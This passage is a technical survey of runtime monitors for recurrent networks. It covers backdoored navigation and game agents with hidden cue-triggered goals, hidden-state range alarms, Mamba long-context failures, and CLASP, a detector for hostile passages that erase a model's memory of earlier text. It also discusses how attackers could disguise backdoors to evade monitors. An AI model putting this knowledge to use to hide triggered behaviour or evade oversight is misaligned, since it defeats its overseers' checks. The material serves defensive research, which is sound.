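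To extract a state machine, they ran the whole training set through the network, recorded the hidden state at every step, and grouped the states with k-means. Each cluster became one state of the machine, and each observed move between clusters became a transition. The paper is inconsistent about whether the clustering used all 64 numbers in each hidden state or a projection of them.

K-means assigns every new hidden state to a cluster, however far away it is, so the method needs a rule for recognising unfamiliar states. For each cluster on the edge of the visited space, the researchers measured the distance from its centre to its border with each neighbouring cluster and used the largest distance as a limit. A hidden state farther from the centre than this limit creates a new state in the machine. The rule applies only to edge clusters, so a hidden state in a gap between inner clusters joins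 the nearest one.

The researchers chose the number of clusters to balance two measures, purity and richness. Purity is the share of sequences that end in a cluster where most other sequences received the same predicted label. Richness is the average number of sequences that end in a cluster, counting only clusters where at least one does. They settled on 15 to 100 clusters, with purities between 93% and 98%. The grid from *DeepStellar* had too few cells in one case and too many in another. For the GRU on digits, it had seven cells and a purity of 19%, so the cells hardly separated the ten digits. For the LSTM on speech, it had 187,660 cells and a purity of 99%, but a richness of only 1.4, which is too few sequences per cell to establish what was normal there.

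The error predictor is a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules learned from examples. It uses six numbers from each run:

- the number of transitions never seen in training
- the number of new states
- the share of training sequences ending in the same cluster that received the same predicted label
- the number of those sequences
- the probability of the whole path, found by multiplying the probabilities of its transitions
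- the average probability of its transitions

The average is useful because one new transition makes the product zero. For example, a path with transition probabilities of 0.6, 0 and 0.3 has a product of 0 but an average of 0.3.

Golshanrad and Faghih trained the tree on runs labelled as correct or mistaken, then compared it with a tree that took the same six numbers from the *DeepStellar* grid. The AUROC for predicting mistakes was:

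| Data | Network | Grid | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Plain | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Digits | LSTM | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Digits | GRU | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Speech | LSTM | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Speech | GRU | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Clusters did better in every case, by 0.06 to 0.10. However, the researchers set no alarm threshold and report no false-alarm rate. To see what 0.92 might mean, suppose the monitor's scores for correct and mistaken answers follow normal distributions with the same spread. A threshold that flags 5% of correct answers would then catch about 63% of mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 inputs were mistakes, the monitor would raise about 32 real alarms and 48 false ones.

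Unfamiliar states may also explain little of the result. The paper reports how much each number contributed to the tree's decisions, as shares of 1. The share of matching labels in the final cluster contributed 0.777 and the number of matching sequences 0.134, while new transitions contributed only 0.050 and new states 0.013. The tree therefore relies mostly on whether a run ended in a cluster where the network's answers are mixed. Such a cluster may still be familiar, for example if it lies between the states for a 4 and a 9. Both of the main numbers also require the final state, so the tree can make its full prediction only after the sequence has ended. The network's own confidence in its answer might pick up the same ambiguity, but the paper does not compare the tree with it.

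A separate experiment provides more direct evidence about departures. The researchers generated 1,000 sets of altered inputs and compared each network's accuracy on all inputs with its accuracy on those that ended in a newly created state. The two distributions of accuracy differed significantly for all five networks. The test does not measure the size of the difference, so we cannot judge from it how useful a new state would be as an alarm.

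The tree needs labelled mistakes, which Golshanrad and Faghih acknowledge are hard to collect. The paper describes the tree's training data variously as a test dataset, a validation dataset and a generated test suite, and does not explain how this data was kept apart from the data behind the AUROC figures. If the two overlapped, the figures are too high.

Researchers have also applied state machines to large language models, most of which are transformers and have no recurrent hidden state. *LUNA* (2023) groups their internal states by grid or by cluster and uses the resulting model to detect abnormal behaviour. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) examines whether such a machine describes the network correctly. It uses sequences from hidden Markov models, artificial processes whose true states and transition probabilities are known, and tests each extracted machine on trajectories not used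 to build it.

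## A navigation agent whose memory cells leave their normal range

When an agent changes its goal, the change can show up in a few of its memory cells. Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) recorded such a change in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, using a small simulated agent that crosses a square grid with holes. The agent starts at the bottom and should reach a destination at the top right. It sees only the 3 × 3 block around it, so it has to remember where it has been and where it is going.

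One version of the agent has a hidden second goal. After a brief cue, it heads for the top left instead and keeps going there once the cue has disappeared. Security researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor. The agent learned the second goal in training, so the states behind it fall outside a monitor's reference set only if that set contains no examples of the cue. Yang and colleagues suggested how a monitor might use these states but did not build one.

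### Three responses to the cue

The researchers compared this compromised agent with a clean one. Both were LSTMs with a 64-unit layer and a 32-unit layer. On grids like those used in training, with no cue, each agent reached the right destination in 93% to 95% of 1,000 trials, so an ordinary test would hardly distinguish them.

To study the internal states, the researchers moved both agents to 27 × 27 grids with roughly 90 to 100 holes. Each agent made 350 runs without the cue and 350 in which the cue appeared at step 12. The holes were in new places each time. The researchers recorded the cell state and the hidden state of every unit, and sorted the reactions into three types:

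- an impulse, in which the values react strongly for a short time and then return to their normal range
- no significant reaction
- a lasting step, in which the values stay outside their normal range for a long time

Impulses and non-reactions occurred in both agents. Only the compromised agent showed the lasting step.

The LSTM's gates explain how a single cue can produce either kind of reaction. As *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, a cell keeps its value indefinitely if its forget gate stays at 1 and its input gate at 0. Suppose a cell normally stays between −1 and 1, the cue pushes it to 3, and nothing new enters afterwards. With a forget gate of 0.5, the cell falls to 1.5 and then to 0.75, so it stays out of range for two steps. With a forget gate of 0.98, it stays out of range for 55 steps.

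Yang and colleagues then manually changed some of the values that had shown lasting steps while the agent was moving. The edits switched its destination, in either direction, but did not affect its ability to avoid holes. This is stronger evidence than the recordings because it shows that these values helped control the goal rather than merely changing along with it. Yang and colleagues don't report how many edits they tried or how often the edits worked.

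The researchers conjectured that an LSTM stores long-term information in very few cells, and later work partly supports this. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained an LSTM to navigate simulated houses without a camera. Ten of its 3,072 internal values were enough to detect with 96% accuracy whether the last move had ended in a collision. Using all of them raised the accuracy to 98%.

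*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The paper attributes the agent's plan to particular channels of the hidden state. Each channel is a grid of values laid over the game board. Ten channels represent the agent's path, and another 29 combine several directions of movement. The plan is therefore easy to locate, but it is spread across many cells.

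### From a lasting step to a range alarm

Yang and colleagues propose a defence that watches the LSTM's internal states during use and, if they move towards abnormal ranges, either alerts the user or resets the states automatically. They don't define "normal range" in numbers, and they give no threshold and no false-alarm rate per step or per run.

A simple range alarm would also go off on the impulses, which occur in the clean agent too. The monitor could instead raise an alarm only after a cell has been out of range for, say, five time steps in a row. In the example above, that rule ignores the impulse and catches the lasting step, but with a delay of about five time steps.

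Choosing which cells to monitor is harder. The researchers found the important ones by comparing runs with and without the cue, which a user who doesn't know the cue cannot do. That user would have to watch all 96 units, or 192 numbers if the monitor reads both the cell state and the hidden state. If each range covers 99.9% of a number's normal values and the numbers vary independently, at least one of the 192 would be out of range on about 17% of normal steps. Together, the ranges form a box around the normal states. A duration rule would remove many of the brief false alarms this box produces.

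The published recordings are not enough to determine how well such an alarm would work, because the main plots show means and standard deviations over 350 runs, not the individual runs. If 3 of the 350 clean runs had contained a lasting step, the mean would have moved by less than 1% of the step's height, too little to see in the plot.

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, built and tested a range alarm on an agent without recurrence. Their agent crosses a small grid with lava in it, and a cue makes it walk into the lava. They recorded 64 neurons over 10,000 episodes without the cue and set each neuron's range between its 2% and 98% quantiles. These ranges exclude 4% of normal values, so about 2.6 of the 64 neurons are out of range at an average normal step, and a single violation is weak evidence that the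 cue is present. The monitor therefore counts violations and flags an episode when the count passes a threshold.

The best version flagged 92% of episodes with the cue and 3% of normal episodes. However, Vyas and colleagues compared nine sets of quantiles and 80 thresholds on episodes that included the cue. A defender who has never seen the cue couldn't choose the best setting this way and might do worse. Vyas and colleagues leave patterns over time, such as a lasting step, to future work.

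### A switch with no cue

The compromised agent sometimes changed its goal by accident. Yang and colleagues measured how often each agent reached the right destination when no cue was present. Both had trained on 17 × 17 grids with 30 holes:

| Grid | Holes | Clean agent | Compromised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 15 | 98.6% | 95.9% |
| 19 × 19 | 19 | 99.5% | 96.2% |
| 23 × 23 | 23 | 99.4% | 88.5% |
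| 27 × 27 | 27 | 99.8% | 79.5% |
| 23 × 23 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

On the empty 23 × 23 grid, the compromised agent went to the top left every time. Without holes, all 1,000 trials are identical, so the 0% represents one failure repeated 1,000 times. In the recordings, the cells with the lasting step left their normal range between about steps 23 and 30, just as they did after a cue, and the agent then went straight to the wrong corner.

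A filter that searched the agent's inputs for the cue would have found nothing, because the agent had seen only ordinary squares, in a sequence that its training did not include. A monitor of the memory cells could in principle have caught the switch, so this is the paper's best argument for watching the hidden state. The researchers suspect that the gates behaved abnormally, for example that an input gate suddenly opened fully or a forget gate dropped close to 0. They also saw the reverse. After a real cue, one of the goal cells fell back at about step 20 and the agent abandoned the second goal.

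Accidental switches also make it harder to record a reference set. On 27 × 27 grids with 27 holes, the compromised agent failed in about a fifth of runs without a cue. The paper doesn't report how many of those failures came from switches and how many from falls into holes. If a user recorded each cell's lowest and highest values on such runs, even one switch could widen the range enough to hide all later ones. Using quantiles instead would help only if switched values made up a smaller share of the recorded values than the quantiles cut off.

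Short reference runs cause the opposite problem, false alarms. *Understanding LSTM* (2019) explains that an LSTM cell's value tends to grow steadily over a continuous stream of inputs if nothing clears it. Forget gates can learn to prevent this, but if a clean agent has a cell that counts steps, that cell might still leave its recorded range simply because the grid is larger and the run longer.

### What a reset would cost

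Yang and colleagues expect clean agents to sometimes show lasting steps too, for example when an agent gets stuck and has to make a long U-turn. They conclude that a lasting step is not enough to identify a compromised agent. This matters more for an automatic reset than for a warning, because a person can dismiss a false warning but the agent cannot recover memory that a reset has erased.

Suppose a clean agent walks up a corridor, finds the end blocked by holes, and has to turn back. It can see only one square in each direction, so it must remember the dead end until it is well away from it. If a memory cell stores this with a value outside its usual range, the monitor raises an alarm and resets the state, which erases the information that the corridor is blocked. The agent may then walk back to the dead end and set off the alarm again.

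Resetting only the out-of-range cells would preserve the rest of the memory. The manual edits suggest that this could restore a compromised agent's original goal without making it fall into holes. On the U-turn, though, the out-of-range cells are the ones that record the dead end, so resetting them would erase information the agent needs.

Experiments by Wijmans and colleagues give an idea of how much a navigation agent can depend on its memory. Their agent reached its destination in 95% of runs in houses it had never visited, receiving only its position, its heading and the goal's location at each step. The researchers then limited its memory by rebuilding the hidden state from zero at each step, using only the last k observations. With k = 1, success was close to 0%, even though the agent still received the goal's location. Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000, half the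 maximum length of a run.

A single reset is milder, because the memory starts to fill again at once. In another experiment, closer to this case, they trained agents to repeat a journey that an earlier agent had made, starting with either that agent's final memory or an empty one. The inherited memory raised the success rate by 4 percentage points and a combined score for success and path length by 13 points. Agents that started with an empty memory still completed most journeys, but by longer routes.

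The loss can also be small. *GOAT-Bench* (2024) tests agents that look for a series of targets in the same house. Clearing one recurrent agent's hidden state between targets reduced its success rate only from 16.8% to 14.9%. The paper suggests that the hidden state had captured little useful information about the house. The resets also came between tasks, when the agent had no half-finished route to forget. A designer could measure the loss before deployment by resetting a clean agent at random moments and counting the extra failures. If the loss is large, the monitor can leave the memory alone and hand control to a person or a simpler program, as Vyas and colleagues propose for self-driving cars.

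### Defences that monitor actions

Two defences published in 2026 monitor the agent's actions but not its hidden state, so they may react later than a hidden-state monitor would. Yang and colleagues point out that a compromised agent could register a cue and change its behaviour only when an important decision comes up. Until then, an action monitor would have nothing to detect, although a memory cell might already be out of range.

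*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) monitors the probabilities the agent assigns to its actions. It scores each step as half the sum of the squared deviations from normal, measured in standard deviations. If an agent normally gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, then probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 are each three standard deviations from normal, and the step's score is (9 + 9)/2 = 9. When the score exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs for five steps in a row, the system starts replacing about half of the agent's actions with the most common action at that point in clean runs.

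In the Atari game Seaquest, the defence raised the agent's average score under attack from 141 to 1,656, close to the 1,663 it scored without an attack. In three competitive games, an extended version of the detector caught 88% to 92% of attacked runs and raised false alarms on 1% of normal runs. The replacement actions suit games that unfold similarly each time. If a grid's holes were in new places, the usual action at step 12 could send the agent into one. Yu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

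The monitor in *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) needs no access to the agent's internals. It uses a separate recurrent network, trained on the agent's observations and actions in a clean environment, and passes that network's output to a Gaussian process, which attaches a variance to each prediction. This variance is larger for unfamiliar combinations of observation and action, and serves as the departure score. Across seven games, the average AUROC was 0.856 when the cue was part of the image and 0.859 when it was an opponent's behaviour. Against a more recent attack, the monitor caught 75% of affected steps in one game and 80% in another, with false alarms on about 10% of normal steps. The monitor only detects attacks and leaves the response to other software.

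Guo and Huang also tested attackers who disguised the harmful actions to lower the score. In the two games tested, either the agent did not learn the hidden behaviour, or its normal play became much worse and the score rose anyway. In another test, a separate program took over from the agent when the cue appeared. The average AUROC was 0.868 for cues in the image and 0.878 for cues from an opponent. A range alarm on the agent's memory cells could miss such a takeover, because the switch happens outside the network.

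## State-space language models: long inputs and erased memory

State-space language models such as Mamba can in principle process text of any length, because their hidden state stays the same size. But many of them perform worse on texts much longer than their training sequences, and an attacker can make them lose information from earlier in the text. A monitor could look for signs of either problem in the hidden state. So far, researchers have mostly dealt with long texts by retraining the models, and with attacks by training detectors on labelled examples.

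The models update their state with this equation:

h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t

Here x_t is the current token, a word or part of a word. A_t determines how much of the old state is kept, and B_t determines how the token enters the new one. The model computes both from the token, so the state can decay quickly at one token and hardly at all at the next. Unlike an LSTM's h_t, the state doesn't pass through a squashing function, so its values aren't confined to a fixed range. Mamba-2, a 2024 version of Mamba, splits each layer's state among parallel heads. For each head, A_t is a single number between 0 and 1, called the decay.

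### States that training never reached

Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, the input is always 1, and the decay a never changes. After t steps, the state is (1 − aᵗ)/(1 − a):

| Decay | Step 2,048 | Step 8,192 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.9999 | 1,852 | 5,592 | 10,000 |

If the training sequences have 2,048 tokens and the decay is 0.99, training covers practically every value the state will ever reach. With a decay of 0.9999, the state at step 8,192 is three times as large as any in training, so the layers that read it were not trained on such values. With a decay of exactly 1, the state can grow without limit. *FG²-GDN* (2026) describes this for plain linear attention, a related design that adds each new item to the state without letting earlier ones fade.

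In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) argue that many recurrent models fail on long inputs because they train on only some of the state distributions that long texts produce. Under this "unexplored states hypothesis", a model overfits to the distributions it trained on and performs badly when a longer text produces others. The failure resembles the drift in self-generated text, but it can occur on entirely ordinary text.

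They first examined the states of the official Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters. The standard deviation of the state was almost twice as large at step 8,192 as at step 2,048, the reported training length. A few heads produced the increase, while most stayed stable.

They also measured perplexity at each position in a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Models trained on short sequences did much worse beyond the training length, and larger models needed longer training sequences to avoid this. An 85-million-parameter model trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens began to fail on longer texts only after about 13 billion tokens of training, 7.5 times the standard recommendation for a model of its size. The update equation did not change during training, so the architecture alone does not cause the failure.

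To find out which part of a long text harms the model's predictions, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu removed the beginning and measured how much the prediction of the next token changed. They call this measure effective remembrance, and it is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If the full text gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the shortened text gives 0.4 and 0.6, the result is 0.3. Removing the opening of an 8,192-token text considerably changed the predictions of a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters, even though the opening should hardly matter by the end. The same comparison could work as a check at run time, though it would require a second pass over the shortened text. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu used it only for analysis.

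### Starting from another text's final state

If unfamiliar states cause the failure, training on such states should fix it even when the training sequences stay short. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested this by changing the initial state, which is normally zero. In state passing, the network starts each training sequence from the final state of a different one. One sequence in ten still starts from zero, so that the network can still process a text from its beginning.

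In the single-number example with a decay of 0.9999, short sequences can then produce the states of long ones. The first sequence ends at 1,852. The second starts there and ends at 3,361, and the fourth ends at 5,592, which one long sequence reaches at step 8,192. One sequence in ten starts at zero, so an average chain contains ten sequences, and a chain of that length ends at about 8,710.

The researchers gave three official Mamba-2 models 100 more training steps, about 0.02% of their original training, with four kinds of initial state:

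| Initial state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slightly better | Still fails | Still fails |
| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states | Much better | Much better | Still fails |
| Final state of a different sequence | Works to 32,000 tokens | Works to 32,000 | Works to 32,000 |
| Final state of the previous part of the same text | Works to 32,000 tokens | Works to 32,000 | Works to 32,000 |

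After 500 steps of state passing, some models that had trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens worked on texts of 128,000 tokens. The best evidence for the hypothesis is that the models in the table improved as their initial states became more realistic. The last two rows also show that a model doesn't have to process long texts in training, since final states from unrelated texts worked about as well.

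A model could achieve good perplexity on a long text while ignoring everything except the last 2,048 tokens, so the researchers tested tasks that depend on older material. State passing improved a 780-million-parameter model's answers to questions about facts scattered through long texts, with reasonable results up to 256,000 tokens. In a copying test, small models trained on sequences of 50 to 100 tokens had to reproduce sequences of length 300. State passing raised the share of correct characters from 27% to 47%.

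Later work suggests that state passing is also useful beyond text. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) studies recurrent models that make predictions from example rows of a table. State passing improved their results on long inputs, whereas training on longer sequences mainly moved the decline to even longer inputs. *SpectralShift* (2026) reviews other methods for Mamba, most of which control how the state evolves, for example by limiting its magnitude. It describes the long-input behaviour of newer designs such as Gated DeltaNet as largely unexplored.

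### Memory that fades too slowly

*Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier blamed a failure to forget. In its account, Mamba-2 stores each item along a direction in its state and retrieves the item by reading along the same direction. If all the directions are perpendicular, the model retrieves the item without interference from others. A Mamba-2 head has room for only 128 perpendicular directions, so in a long text the items overlap, and each retrieval also picks up traces of other items. Old items therefore have to fade for recent ones to remain readable.

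Some old information hardly faded in the models the researchers examined. Three of the first eight heads in one layer of the 370-million-parameter model retained more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after about 8,000 tokens. A decay factor of 0.9999 per token would have left about 45%. The researchers then hid a five-digit number in filler text and asked the models to recall it. All but the smallest model were nearly perfect up to 8,000 tokens. Beyond 16,000, they did poorly or failed completely even when the number was close to the end, so simple loss of old memories cannot explain the result.

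Chen and colleagues could reduce the problem without retraining. One method multiplied every decay by 0.9999 and the strength of new material by 0.75. After 32,768 steps, the extra decay alone cuts an old contribution to 4% of what it would have been. Another method kept only the last r tokens in the state, by subtracting what remained of everything before them:

h_t − (a_{t−r+1} × … × a_t) h_{t−r}

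Both improved predictions on long texts, although the first made them worse on short ones. The sliding window removes only old material, so its success is direct evidence that this material was harming predictions.

The researchers concluded that a model learns to forget only when its training sequences hold more information than its state can store. The minimum training length needed for this grew linearly with the size of the state. Their fitted line gives about 20,000 tokens for the 130-million-parameter model, whose state contains 4.8 million numbers, and about 62,000 for the 370-million-parameter model, whose state contains 12.9 million.

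The two explanations are compatible, because a decay very close to 1 both preserves old material and lets the state keep moving into unfamiliar territory. But they lead to different remedies. Chen and colleagues recommend longer training sequences, while Buitrago Ruiz and Gu needed only different initial states. It is puzzling that Chen and colleagues found such long sequences necessary, since by default they too started sequences from the final states of earlier ones. Part of the reason may be that they tested for forgetting on million-token texts.

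The papers also disagree about the sequence length used to train the official Mamba-2 models. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu give 2,048 tokens, and Chen and colleagues give 8,000. If the longer figure is right, the standard deviation almost doubled within the range that training covered, so the increase would not be evidence of unexplored states. The state-passing results would still support the hypothesis. Someone building a reference set could avoid relying on either figure by recording states up to the greatest length at which the model still performs well.

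### The norm as a departure score

The measurements in both papers show what a simple runtime alarm would have to handle, though neither paper proposes one. An obvious departure score is the norm of the state, the square root of the sum of its squared values.

In the model repaired by state passing, however, the norm was larger than in the original at almost all positions. Large states are not harmful in themselves. The important factor in these experiments was whether the distribution kept changing after the training length, and in the repaired model it stayed roughly constant. A threshold taken from the original model could therefore flag healthy states in the repaired one, so the monitor would need a new reference set after any such retraining.

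A single norm for the whole state can also hide a change in a few heads. Suppose a model has 100 heads, each with a norm of 1, so the full state has a norm of 10. If one head's norm triples, the full norm rises only to 10.4. A monitor that scored each head separately would detect the threefold increase but would also raise more false alarms. Chen and colleagues found that even within one head, a few extreme channels caused most of the increase in variance.

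Like a box, the norm ignores correlation between values. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, artificial states with the same mean and variance as real ones did not repair the failure. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suspect this is because the values in larger models depend on each other more strongly, which independent noise cannot reproduce. A monitor that checks norms would probably accept many of these artificial states as normal.

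For long inputs, a simple token counter is also an alternative to monitoring the norm. A counter that raised an alarm at token 2,049 would catch every text longer than the training sequences without access to the state. The norm would add something only if it could distinguish the long texts that increase the model's error from those that do not, and neither paper compares the norm with the error for individual texts.

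How much a long input harms the model depends on the task. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) reports on a Mamba-based model trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. Within that length, the model found a hidden number nearly every time, but its success rate fell to 76% at about 2,000 tokens and 22% at 16,000. On a set of more realistic tasks, its score stayed between 10.2 and 11.2 from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. With only 20 examples per task, a small decline could have gone unnoticed, but an alarm on every long text would clearly have been more useful for the hidden-number task than for the realistic ones.

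### Detecting passages that erase memory

A short hostile passage in a document can make the hidden state decay so fast that the model permanently loses much of what it read earlier. A norm monitor would need a lower limit to catch this, and even that might fail. In the single-number example with a decay of 0.9999, the state at step 8,000 is about 5,507. If the decay drops to 0.3 for ten steps, the state falls to about 1.5. Every normal run passes through values this small at the start, so a lower limit that ignores position would not flag it. A movement score would catch the fall, because no normal run drops by thousands in ten steps.

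Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026), in *CLASP*, built a detector for such passages that does raise alarms, but it learns from labelled attacks. It runs as a separate filter, before the document reaches the language model it protects:

1. A Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters reads the document.
2. At each token, the program records the outputs of 26 of the model's 64 blocks, or layers. It keeps 45 individual values that hostile passages tend to raise, and 14 statistics for each block, such as the mean, the norm and several percentiles. This makes 409 numbers per token.
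3. XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, turns these numbers into a score for the token.
4. The filter flags the document if any token scores above a threshold.

The block outputs are distinct from the hidden state, and their norm jumps when a hostile passage shrinks the hidden state's norm. A detector can use this jump, but detecting it doesn't measure how much memory the model has lost.

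The researchers made three copies of each of 2,483 résumés. They left the first unchanged, inserted one or two hostile passages into the second, and put harmless passages of similar form in the same places in the third. The third copy keeps the classifier from learning to flag any inserted text. It also shows that the signal comes from the content of the passages, because the feature values that rose most in hostile passages were mostly lower than usual in the harmless ones.

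The researchers grouped 15 hostile passages into three families by strategy. They tested the classifier first on passages it had been trained on, then on single passages left out of training, and finally on whole families left out of training. The results below use the 200 most informative of the 409 numbers. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, so it is high only when both are high.

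| Hostile passages in the test | Document precision | Document detection rate | Document F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All known from training | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 95.9% |
| One passage unfamiliar, average | 97.7% | 96.3% | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| First family unfamiliar | 95.2% | 93.5% | 94.3% | 78.2% |
| Second family unfamiliar | 97.9% | 98.7% | 98.3% | 80.7% |
| Third family unfamiliar | 81.8% | 82.6% | 82.2% | 78.7% |
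| Average of the three families | 91.6% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 79.2% |

Document scores hold up better than token scores because one confident detection is enough to flag a document. The third family was the exception because many of its documents contained no token with a high enough score. Since a third of the documents were hostile, the table implies that about 0.4% of harmless documents were falsely flagged when all passages were known, and about 9% when the third family was unfamiliar. Precision would be lower if fewer than a third of the documents were hostile.

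The tests with unfamiliar passages probably overstate how well the filter would work in use. When the researchers left out a single passage, the test set still contained the 14 familiar ones, which raised the score. They also used the test data to choose a new threshold for each experiment. The best threshold for tokens was 0.36 when all passages were known but only 0.06 to 0.26 when a family was unfamiliar. A user who fixed the threshold in advance would therefore miss more unfamiliar passages, as Le Mercier and colleagues acknowledge.

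Lowering the threshold enough to catch nearly all hostile tokens is not practical either. When the filter had to detect 99% of hostile tokens from an unfamiliar family, its precision fell to 0.8%, 10.4% and 1.1% for the three families. Because hostile tokens made up only about half a percent of the text, the precision for the first family implies that the filter flagged about two-thirds of all harmless tokens.

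The most severe false alarms involved semicolons, dashes, the pronoun "I" and words that introduce a speaker. Le Mercier and colleagues warn that such errors could disadvantage applicants with certain writing styles or language backgrounds, and recommend that a person review every flagged résumé. They did not test other types of document, other languages or attackers who adapt to the filter. They expect the filter to work on other documents without retraining, but résumés contain unusually many semicolons and first-person statements, so its errors and thresholds may differ elsewhere.

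### Learning attacks or learning normal behaviour

CLASP learns to distinguish hostile tokens from harmless ones using examples of both, rather than testing whether the hidden state has left its normal trajectory. It scores each token separately. The block outputs depend on earlier text, because Mamba computes them from its hidden state, but the classifier never compares one token's outputs with those of its neighbours. The researchers chose this design to stop the classifier from memorising the 15 passages word by word. The design also prevents it from using the words that follow to resolve an ambiguous opening.

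How well the classifier generalises therefore depends on how closely a new attack resembles the old ones in the block outputs. The average for unfamiliar families is encouraging, but the third family shows that this resemblance can be weak. There is also no particular reason to expect the classifier to react to a long, harmless document whose states drift away from those in training, because its training included no examples of that problem.

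A monitor that learns only from normal runs could in principle detect both problems and previously unseen attacks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) includes a test in which detectors train only on trusted data and must catch abnormal behaviour the first time it occurs. The test is not specific to recurrent models. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses no labelled attacks. Its method scores how a representation changes from one layer to the next, so it too provides little information about how a recurrent state changes from one token to the next.

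The closest test on Mamba, in the single-author preprint *SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026), was not encouraging. It monitored A_t instead of the hidden state. The score was the largest decay factor, which shows how quickly the longest-lasting part of the memory fades. With one layer and a threshold set on harmless text, the monitor flagged 67% to 72% of harmless prompts across three model sizes. Its F1 was between 0.59 and 0.65, below the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging every prompt, since half of the 500 prompts were hostile.

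A threshold set on harmless text should flag only a small share of similar text, so the high false-alarm rate suggests that the calibration and test texts differed or that the procedure failed in some other way. The result is therefore only weak evidence against learning from normal runs in general. A second version used 24 layers and was trained on labelled attacks. It reached an F1 of 0.96, with false alarms on 6% of harmless prompts, but its F1 fell to 0.84 against attackers who knew about the monitor. Because both the number of layers and the training data changed, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the labels. Bonetto could have separated the two effects by fitting a model of normal behaviour to the same 24 layers, using only harmless text.

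## Game-playing agents: comparing predicted and observed latent states

Some game-playing agents predict what the next frame will contain. A monitor can compare that prediction with the agent's estimate after the frame arrives, without needing examples of attacks or faults. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2025, first posted in 2023), Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues built an alarm on this comparison to detect lasting changes in a game, such as a door that no longer opens, without choosing a threshold by hand. Their score measures how surprising a step is given the history, not how far the hidden state is from familiar ones.

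### The recurrent state-space model

Their agent is DreamerV2, which learns a world model and then practises on games that the model imagines. The world model is a recurrent state-space model, which splits the agent's memory into two parts. The hidden state h_t is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same value. The stochastic state z_t is a compressed description of the present moment, which the network draws at random from a probability distribution. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, presents this as a general pattern for world models. Each step runs as follows:

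1. The network computes h_t from the previous hidden state, the previous stochastic state and the last action.
2. From h_t alone, it predicts how likely each value of z_t is. This prediction is the prior, p(z_t | h_t).
3. The new frame x_t arrives, and the network estimates z_t again with the frame's help. This estimate is the posterior, q(z_t | h_t, x_t).
4. The agent chooses its next action from h_t and z_t.

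Unlike in an LSTM, the frame doesn't affect h_t until the next step, so a monitor has a genuine prediction to check.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

KL[q ‖ p] = Σ q(z) ln(q(z)/p(z))

The sum runs over all possible values of z. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, and it is large when the frame shows something to which the prior assigned a very low probability. DreamerV2's training loss includes this divergence as a term, so training reduces it, and it should be small on a familiar game.

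### Deriving the alarm

To decide when to raise an alarm, Zollicoffer and colleagues compare the divergence with a second quantity that the same model computes at the same step, rather than with a fixed threshold. A threshold that suits a simple grid game may be useless for a simulated robot, and tuning it requires some idea of how large the changes will be.

For this they replace the hidden state with an empty one, h_0, which contains no history. The model can then make a blank guess, p(z_t | h_0), and an estimate from the frame alone, q(z_t | h_0, x_t). If the frame is informative, the frame-only estimate should be closer to the full posterior than the blank guess is. The researchers first express this improvement as a difference between two cross-entropies. Each cross-entropy equals a KL divergence plus the entropy of the posterior, so the entropy cancels and leaves a difference between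 two divergences. The monitor stays silent as long as:

KL[q(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_t)] ≤ KL[q(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_0)] − KL[q(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ q(z_t | h_0, x_t)]

It raises an alarm when the left side is larger. The right side serves as a threshold, which the model recomputes for every frame.

If each divergence is written as an average of logarithms, the full posterior's logarithm cancels on the right. This leaves the average of ln(q(z_t | h_0, x_t)/p(z_t | h_0)), weighted by the full posterior. The left side is the same average with h_t in place of h_0. An alarm therefore means that the frame changed the model's estimate more with the history than it would have without it, whereas in a familiar game the history should make frames less surprising.

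### One normal step and one novel step

Suppose z_t has only two values, "door open" and "door closed", and the agent has just used its key on the door. In the normal step the door opens, and in the novel step it stays closed. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| | Normal step | Novel step |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, from the history | 0.90 open | 0.90 open |
| Posterior, from the history and the frame | 0.98 open | 0.98 closed |
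| Blank guess | 0.50 open | 0.50 open |
| Estimate from the frame alone | 0.95 open | 0.95 closed |
| Left side | 0.05 | 2.16 |
| Right side | 0.595 − 0.012 = 0.58 | 0.595 − 0.012 = 0.58 |
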